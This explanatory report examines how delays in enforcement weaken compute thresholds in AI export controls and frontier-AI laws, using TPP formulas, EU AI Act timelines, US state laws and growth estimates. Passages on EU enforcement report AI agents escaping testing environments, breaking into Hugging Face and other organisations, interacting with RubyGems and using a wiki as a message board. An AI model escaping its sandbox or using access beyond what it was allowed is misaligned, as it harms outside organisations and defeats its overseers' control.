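# How enforcement delays weaken compute-based AI governance among allied countries

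## What are compute thresholds, and what is enforcement lag?

Compute-based AI governance regulates artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, used to train and run it. Since 2022, governments have introduced two kinds of compute-based rules. Export controls restrict who may buy the most powerful chips, and AI safety laws place duties on companies whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Both use a compute threshold, which is a number written into the legal text. Governments need time to agree on that number, persuade other countries to adopt something similar, and catch those who ignore it. Meanwhile, chips get faster and training runs get larger. This delay is called enforcement lag, and how much damage it does depends on what the thresholds measure and how the rules rely on one another.

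### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would take 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^14) seconds to reach it, or a little over a thousand years. Ten thousand such chips would take 39 days at full speed. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take a little over three months.

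American export rules measure the chip and not the training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is the rule that introduced the present measure, total processing performance (TPP). The bureau, BIS for short, is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Its formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2. A chip with 150 MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the level at which the 2023 rule began to require a licence for exports to China and a number of other countries. A chip with 300 MacTOPS on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 as well, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting its speed on shorter, easier numbers. A buyer could still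 wire together three chips of 1,600 in place of one of 4,800. The rule therefore has another test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs a licence if its density reaches 5.92, that is, if it packs that performance into about 270 square millimetres or less.

To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The chip at the 4,800 line therefore counts as 0.3 of an H100, and the ten thousand chips in the training run above come to about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Some rules limit the total TPP of a whole data centre, and those limits can be converted in the same way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting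 GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the American remote-access rule of November 2026, which sets a limit of 12,000,000. That is about 760 H100s.

The conversion is rough. Nvidia's H100 and later H200 have about the same TPP, so a count by TPP treats them as equal, but the H200 reads its memory faster, which helps a good deal in running large models. When BIS wrote a rule for H200-class chips in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

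Regulators used similar measures before TPP. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) changed the measure for whole computers from millions of theoretical operations per second to weighted trillions. The rule implemented a change that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, had agreed to four months earlier, in December 2005.

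### Why governments regulate through compute

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that can easily be copied, whereas compute relies on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four relevant properties of compute. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to supply chips. It is also quantifiable, as the sums above show. Finally, its supply chain is extremely concentrated, since a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the making of the lithography machines that print the circuits. Each advanced chip also costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a large purchase is hard to pass off as something else.

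Sastry and colleagues argue that a government with this control over hardware can see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules against reckless use. They concede that some dangerous systems need little compute, so regulators would have to deal with those by other means.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, turn that concession into an objection to the whole approach. They argue that compute is a poor proxy for danger and that officials adopted it because they could count it. They point to the Ukrainian military, which runs small AI models on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A chip threshold set for data centres would not cover such a system, even if a government enforced it promptly. Their other main example, DeepSeek, is less clear-cut. The Chinese company trained its R1 model on chips that complied with American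 export controls, which Gupta and Reddie take as evidence that limits on hardware do not reliably limit capability. But those chips were Nvidia H800s, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The United States did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, so the case is at least partly an example of a threshold introduced late.

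### Chip thresholds and training compute thresholds

A chip threshold limits who may obtain hardware. Exporters need a licence for chips above the threshold, and the government can refuse it. The threshold itself imposes no safety duty on someone who obtains the chips lawfully, whatever they train.

A training compute threshold determines which developers have safety duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the next president revoked the order in January 2025, and some US states have since passed their own laws. Britain has no such threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement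 with the companies.

Chip export controls and training compute thresholds can fail separately. If a company in Shanghai trains a model on smuggled H100s and offers it to customers in Paris, the American chip control has failed, but the European duties still apply because they attach to models on the EU market, regardless of where the hardware came from.

Smuggling makes the threshold much harder to check. Ansari notes that the European, American and British arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of verifying them. A regulator can compare a developer's figure with other records, such as chip sales, cloud bills and export licences, but a cluster of smuggled chips leaves few genuine records. By the arithmetic above, about 3,000 hidden H100s could train a model past 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months.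 If the developer then keeps the model at home, or gives the EU a training figure below the threshold, European officials have little evidence to contradict it.

Schemes fare worse if they depend on knowing where the chips are. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with a built-in security processor, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe one of the more ambitious schemes, in which the processor would let a chip's owner prove to a foreign inspector what the chip had been doing. For the proof to mean much, an international body would also need a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, because a state could otherwise do its forbidden training on chips outside the system. A state could stockpile ordinary chips for this purpose while they are still legal, and chips that smugglers divert today could end up in the same unregistered stock. Aarne and Petrie expect that small amounts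 of unregistered compute would not stop such a system from governing the most powerful models. The damage from diversion therefore depends on the number of chips, and a few hundred missing H100s would do much less damage than a few hundred thousand.

### The five stages of enforcement lag

Enforcement lag is the time between someone recognising a risk or loophole and a rule against it applying in practice. It has five stages. In the table's invented example, a country called Northland restricts exports of fast chips, and a manufacturer releases a new one just under the limit.

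| Stage | What happens in the example | Month in which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | In month 0 an engineer reports that the new chip trains models almost as well as the banned one. The trade ministry eventually agrees. | 5 |
| Making the rule | The ministry drafts a lower limit, consults the industry and brings the rule into force. | 12 |
| Aligning allies | Eastland, whose factories make a rival chip, adopts the same limit. | 19 |
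| Detecting breaches | Customs officers find a consignment with false papers. | 27 |
| Imposing a sanction | A court fines the exporter. | 40 |

The total lag is 40 months, but the rule has some effect long before that. Northland's law-abiding firms stop selling in month 12 and Eastland's in month 19. Only the smuggler continues undisturbed until month 27 or later. Because the stages overlap, adding up separate estimates for each one tends to overstate the total. For example, Northland's customs officers can start looking for breaches in month 12, while the diplomats are still talking to Eastland.

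The start of the example resembles what happened after the first American chip controls of October 2022. According to CSIS, Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower chips, which BIS later judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS issued the revised rule a year after the original.

Governments also choose some of the delay. Advance notice makes honest firms more likely to comply, but it also lets others buy before the controls take effect. Companies asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security for longer notice of new controls so that they could study the rules and train their staff. The Bureau replied that six months' notice of the October 2022 rule would have given buyers in China time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It settled on 30 days for most of the 2023 revision.

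### Coverage gaps and deliberate loosening

Restricted compute can reach a buyer even when enforcement is prompt, through a coverage gap, which is conduct that defeats a rule's purpose but that the rule does not prohibit. Suppose a company that cannot import Northland's chips rents time on them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. Northland's law covers only the shipping of chips, so the rental would continue even if officials enforced the law perfectly from the first day. The United States faced this problem, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against using "remote computing arrangements" to get round the controls.

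Once officials recognise a gap in the rules, the time they take to introduce a new rule counts as lag. Only what passes through the gap after they recognise it is a result of that delay, although a more alert government might have recognised the problem sooner.

Deliberate loosening is a decision to allow what the rule used to stop. In Northland, a new government might decide that chip exports bring in money and keep foreign buyers dependent on its products, and start granting licences that its predecessor refused. An American example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January. Before then, BIS presumed that it would deny a licence to send an H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, under conditions that include independent testing in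 the United States and a cap on shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. The licence requirement still begins at a far lower TPP, so the chip threshold alone doesn't show that the policy was loosened.

A count of chips in Chinese data centres does not distinguish licensed H200s from smuggled ones. Dates can also mislead. BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announced that May that it would not enforce it, but most of the text remained in the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Measuring enforcement lag from the first and last of these dates would give about 22 months, though for most of that time the government did not intend to enforce the rule. Gupta and Reddie treat both the licensing of H200s and the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule as policy reversals,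 which they blame on Washington's failure to define the harm that the controls were meant to prevent. Whether or not they are right about the cause, neither reversal belongs in an estimate of the damage done by slow enforcement.

### Allies, partners and their timing

The allies are the EU states, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Partners are trading hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia, whose resellers, ports and data centres handle chips that other countries design and make.

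American firms lead in chip design, but CSIS says the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold key chokepoints further along the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce cutting-edge AI chips. Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer. After the October 2022 export controls, an American official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

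How much an ally's timing matters depends on what it sells. If one country has the only supplier, as the Netherlands does with ASML, that country can cut off supply alone, but sales continue until it acts. If firms in several countries make competing products, as with many other chipmaking tools, buyers can turn to whichever country restricts exports last. For finished AI chips, the United States depends less on its allies' laws, because its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It still depends on allies to find breaches, because American officials cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia on their own authority.

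An ally's controls can also leave a gap even when they take effect on time. CSIS found that most allies can add a product to a control list but have no real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. After Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in July 2019, Japanese firms legally moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, and supply continued.

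## How long do frontier AI laws take to become enforceable?

The European Union agreed on its training compute threshold in December 2023, but its regulator could not fine developers for ignoring the attached duties until August 2026, about 32 months later. California's law became enforceable three months after the governor signed it. Much of the difference comes from the two-year delay that European legislators chose to write into their law, whereas California's legislators included almost none.

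### The European timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants or scoring exams. It set no separate duties for general-purpose models and had no compute threshold. In June 2023, the European Parliament asked for duties on what it called foundation models. That December, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the 10^25 FLOP presumption.

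| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage | Months since agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – | – |
| Political agreement, including the 10^25 FLOP presumption | December 2023 | 32 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 8 | 8 |
| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 | 20 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 | 32 |
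| Duties begin for models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | 12 | 44 |

Drafting, voting and publication account for 8 of the 32 months between the agreement and enforceability. The other 24 are waiting periods written into the Act. The lag is 38 months if counted from the Parliament's position of June 2023, when the risk was already recognised.

The extra two years in the last row mainly help companies that keep an old model in service. Leading developers replace their models several times a year, so most of what they sell in 2027 will have come out after August 2025 and will not be exempt.

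The August 2026 date could easily have been postponed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that has since moved the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

### American states and South Korea

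California, New York and South Korea all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The next table shows the wait for enforcement from each law's final approval, which is the last vote in the EU and South Korea and the governor's signature in the American states. By this measure, the EU's wait is 26 months.

| Law | Final approval | Duties begin | Fines possible from | Months from approval to fines |
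|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 26 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | 25 or more |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 12 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 5 to 6 |

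SB 53 places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Many of the leading companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks, so they had little to build from scratch. The penalties are also light, at up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company of that size.

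The three-month figure understates how long California took to get an enforceable law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold and would have imposed heavier duties. A state senator introduced it in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced, which is still much faster than the EU's path from proposal to enforcement, which took more than five years.

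New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers then had a year to prepare. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers, who will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

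According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, about a year and a half after the bill was signed and a year after its other requirements take effect. A company can write its own safety framework, but it must find an outside auditor, and few firms have experience auditing frontier AI developers.

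South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. The science ministry set the 10^26 FLOP threshold by decree and said it would impose no fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. South Korea therefore has the smallest penalty in the table and one of the longest waits, so heavy penalties alone do not explain long phase-in periods. The wait is also open-ended because the ministry can extend the grace period without a vote, whereas the EU fixed its enforcement date in the EU AI Act.

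### A withdrawn threshold and two countries without one

The revoked American executive order had the fastest start. President Biden signed it in October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies above the order's threshold. He could move that quickly because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, and did not need a vote in Congress. His successor was also able to revoke the order without a vote, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

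BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it by the time of the revocation. The revocation was meant to loosen regulation, but slow rulemaking made it easier. The new administration could simply drop the proposal, whereas it would have had to repeal a completed rule formally and publish reasons that a court could review.

Britain promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024, but it still had no equivalent of the AI Act in autumn 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the two systems. It relies instead on its AI Security Institute, which had around 250 staff by then, about 90 of them technical. In November 2024, a year after its founding, the institute published a test of an Anthropic model, 20 months before the EU could demand access to one. The institute has no power to demand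 access, so its speed depends on companies continuing to grant it.

Japan's government sent its AI Promotion Act to parliament in February 2025, and the law was fully in effect by September. It contains no compute threshold and no fines. Companies have a general duty to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give guidance. Companies had little to oppose and the law needs no inspectorate, which probably explains much of why it took effect so quickly.

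### What the EU can now do, and what it has done

The Commission enforces the European duties itself, through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in steps. Article 91 of the Act lets the office demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly and ask for access, including to source code. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Before ordering any of these, the office can open a structured dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

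Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). This matters for a compute threshold because the Commission depends on developers to report how much compute they used in training.

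The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained what they covered in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent the theft of their models, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. A larger group had to explain how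 they comply with copyright rules.

These were gentle first steps. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that fails to answer gets a second request before it risks a fine. Virkkunen also said the office had not written to every developer, since it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

By October the office was taking a firmer approach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the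 Euronews report, adds that the office sent both companies formal requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

The office's powers may not cover such cases. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises hard questions of interpretation. If a court ruled that the Act does not cover unreleased models, an earlier enforcement date would not have closed that gap.

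The first fine under the AI Act's model rules is probably a long way off. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about 27 months after the duties began. At the same pace, the first AI Act fine would come around November 2028, almost five years after the agreement on the threshold. This estimate is based on a single case, and the AI Office might move faster against an obvious breach. But Christoph notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience in competition cases.

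### The people who have to enforce it

Stan (2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Official figures are slightly higher. A Commission official told Soares (2026) that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In June, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

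By the official's figures, the technical safety and compliance units have about 72 people between them. More than 30 companies are answering requests at once, so there are roughly two officials per company, even before any are assigned to evaluate models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 people.

Recruitment has been slow. According to Transformer, the office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following July, it was still 15 short of that total. Transformer blames salaries far below those at AI companies, a hiring process that takes months and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. The British institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire most nationalities for many technical jobs.

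The Commission has asked for 38 extra posts. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, presents that expansion as already under way, but Soares reports that it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, thinks the office should focus its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models. A compute threshold helps by narrowing the list of developers.

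### Why legislators allow time to prepare

Companies need time to work out whether a law covers them, write the required documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The delay also gives regulators time to hire staff, write guidance and learn how the companies work before having to judge them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the year from August 2025 as one of "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers supplied information and officials pressed them to improve how they assess risks. The Commission says it will keep using these dialogues first and turn to its formal powers where they fail.

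The late arrival of official guidance is a good argument for the European grace year. The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. The code was due in May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Without the extra year, developers could have faced fines of 3 per cent of turnover for misreading duties after only three weeks with the guidance. Some would have gone to court, and an early defeat for the Commission could have delayed enforcement against everyone else.

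The AI Office's hiring shows that authorities may not be ready when a grace period ends, and national governments did worse. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for AI supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The rules that the EU postponed, those for high-risk systems, depend heavily on national authorities.

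OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Until then, the Commission could ask the company for documents or access to the models, but it could not penalise a refusal.

### Do companies comply before the fines start?

The delay in enforcement would matter little if companies obeyed the law as soon as their duties began. The code of practice is a test of this, because companies could sign it a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Transformer counted 27 signatories by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it.

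Signing placed little burden on companies, however, and brought benefits. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission also said that in the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Meta still refused to sign, and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

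Companies' conduct after signing is better evidence, and it is mixed. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training data. Euractiv found that a year later, many had published only sketchy summaries or none, and some had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright. A detailed summary could help authors and publishers sue, so companies had a reason not to publish one until someone could compel them.

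Incident reporting was unreliable too. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes code for the Ruby programming language. Soares notes that the Commission later admitted OpenAI had not submitted the incident report the Act required. OpenAI was a signatory, and the duty had been in force for nine months. By 7 September, with the enforcement powers in place, the company had reported another incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The threat of fines may have contributed to the change, but the report is weak evidence of better behaviour because, according to KIberblick, the Commission would not say when it arrived.

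The EU had more success getting access to models. By June 2026, Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, when the company could still have refused without penalty. By 10 September, the agency was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The claim that firms comply early is therefore true of some duties but not others. Companies signed the code and talked to officials well before August 2026, and at least one offered access to a model. They complied less reliably where disclosure could lead to lawsuits or embarrassment. The grace year produced some compliance, but it was not equivalent to a year of enforcement. Some of the early compliance also can't be credited to the AI Act, since several signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed.

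## What happens to a fixed compute threshold while it waits?

The EU's training compute threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP throughout the 32 months between the political agreement and the first possible fines. In that time, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 73-fold, if it kept to its long-run trend. Developers also learned to reach the same capability with far less compute. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, and misses capable models that took less compute to train.

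### Growth in chips and training runs

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most widely used growth figures. According to its *Trends in AI* page, last updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, it grew by a factor of roughly 6. Each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance every year.

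Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because developers are using more chips for their largest runs and making those runs longer. This can't continue indefinitely, since at present rates the largest run's share of newly sold computing power doubles every year. Epoch expects the trends to last until 2030, but the fivefold rate is less reliable for predicting the next ten years than for describing the past few.

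Nvidia has released a new generation or a major upgrade about once a year since the H100 became available in September 2022. The H200 followed in spring 2024, the first Blackwell chips at the end of that year, and Blackwell Ultra in the second half of 2025. Nvidia scheduled the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026. A new chip's effect is delayed because developers first have to train models on it and publish them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the H100's effect to July 2023, ten months after its release.

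Faster chips affect a chip threshold differently from a training compute threshold. The 2023 American licensing threshold is 0.3 of the TPP of an H100, but only about 0.13 of that of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000. Buyers limited to importing chips below the threshold fall further behind with each generation, and the control becomes stricter without anyone amending it. It also starts to cover ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers, was already over the threshold in 2023, and Nvidia made a slower version for China.

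Delaying a chip rule does harm mainly by letting buyers import more chips before it takes effect, and the last months of a delay matter most. If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 each year and a buyer's share of them stays constant, about 61 per cent of what the buyer acquires during a 12-month delay arrives in the second six months. Halving the delay would prevent those later purchases.

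### Growth in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. Published estimates of its growth range from about 3 times a year to about 60 times.

The lowest of these comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a group led by Hans Gundlach of MIT estimated about threefold from the falling prices of open models.

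The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he measured how fast the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach it fell. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose himself, was about 60-fold.

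Much of the difference comes from what the two methods count. Epoch's estimate uses models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Scher's includes the later training that teaches a model to reason through problems, which became important only in 2024. He also measured catch-up, or how fast other developers can match an existing result. Followers have an advantage because they know the result is possible and can train on the leading model's answers.

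The data are also sparse. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Scher had only a handful of models at each level. The fitted rate was a factor of about 2 per year at one level and almost 30,000 at another. A reader objected that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and Scher replied that he did not trust the exact number either. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

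Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the method used, even within a single study. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the main statistical model gave a 6-fold gain a year, a simpler regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons of models gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold. Anson Ho, who worked on both this study and Epoch's earlier one, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He also warned that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

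Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs, a standard design before 2017, and small transformers, the design that replaced them. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and to reach a higher level, about one twenty-ninth. Most of the other improvements they tested gave about the same gain at every size, and together those gains came to less than tenfold. They conclude that progress has been much slower for small training runs than the usual estimates imply. But they ran their experiments below 10^18 FLOP, and Ho calls their extrapolation to 10^23 heroic.

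For large training runs, 3 times a year is therefore a cautious rate, and 10 times a year is a reasonable central estimate. Neither rate is safe to apply to runs thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier.

### From months of delay to threshold drift

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of g^(L/12) in L months. This formula gives the threshold drift over any enforcement lag, which is how much a fixed threshold's position changes relative to current technology. The table applies it to four of the enforcement lags described earlier.

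| Wait for enforcement | Months | Frontier training compute (5× a year) | Computing power of new chips (2.5× a year) | Efficiency at 3× a year | Efficiency at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, from signature | 3 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| New York, from signature | 12 | 5× | 2.5× | 3× | 10× |
| South Korea, from final vote | 25 | 29× | 6.7× | 9.9× | 120× |
| EU, from political agreement | 32 | 73× | 12× | 19× | 460× |

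When the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the model with the largest known estimate of training compute was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was a fifth of that. If the largest training runs then grew 73-fold by August 2026, they reached about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold was less than 0.3 per cent of that.

Individual training runs deviate from the trend. The largest model of 2024 in Epoch's database, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used somewhat less compute than Gemini Ultra. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That was a ninefold increase on Gemini Ultra in 14 months, whereas the trend would have given a 6.5-fold increase. The 73-fold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the threshold would still be far below the frontier.

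Efficiency gains have the opposite effect on what the threshold covers. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 took about 5 × 10^23 by August 2026. At 10-fold a year, it took about 2 × 10^22. At 60-fold, it would have taken about 2 × 10^20, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That is hard to believe, which suggests that Scher's highest figure describes short bursts of catching up rather than a rate that lasts for years.

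Cheaper chips add to the effect. Over 32 months, the price of a given amount of computation falls by a factor of about 2.9. If efficiency also triples each year, the same capability becomes about 54 times cheaper. A training run that cost $50 million at the end of 2023 would cost a little over $900,000 32 months later.

A fixed threshold keeps falling out of date after enforcement starts. If the Commission had been able to fine developers in 2024, the threshold would have been close to the frontier for the first cases, but by 2026 it would have been just as out of date as it is now. Faster enforcement reduces the time in which developers can ignore their duties, but only revising the threshold keeps it current.

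### More models above the threshold than a regulator can examine

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds. It starts by estimating how fast the world's total AI compute will grow. Extrapolating from past growth in training compute gives a factor of 6.3 a year, while a more detailed forecast of chip supply and use gives 3.4. Giving the second figure three times the weight of the first produces an estimate of 4.1. The paper then assumes that 40 per cent of this compute will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

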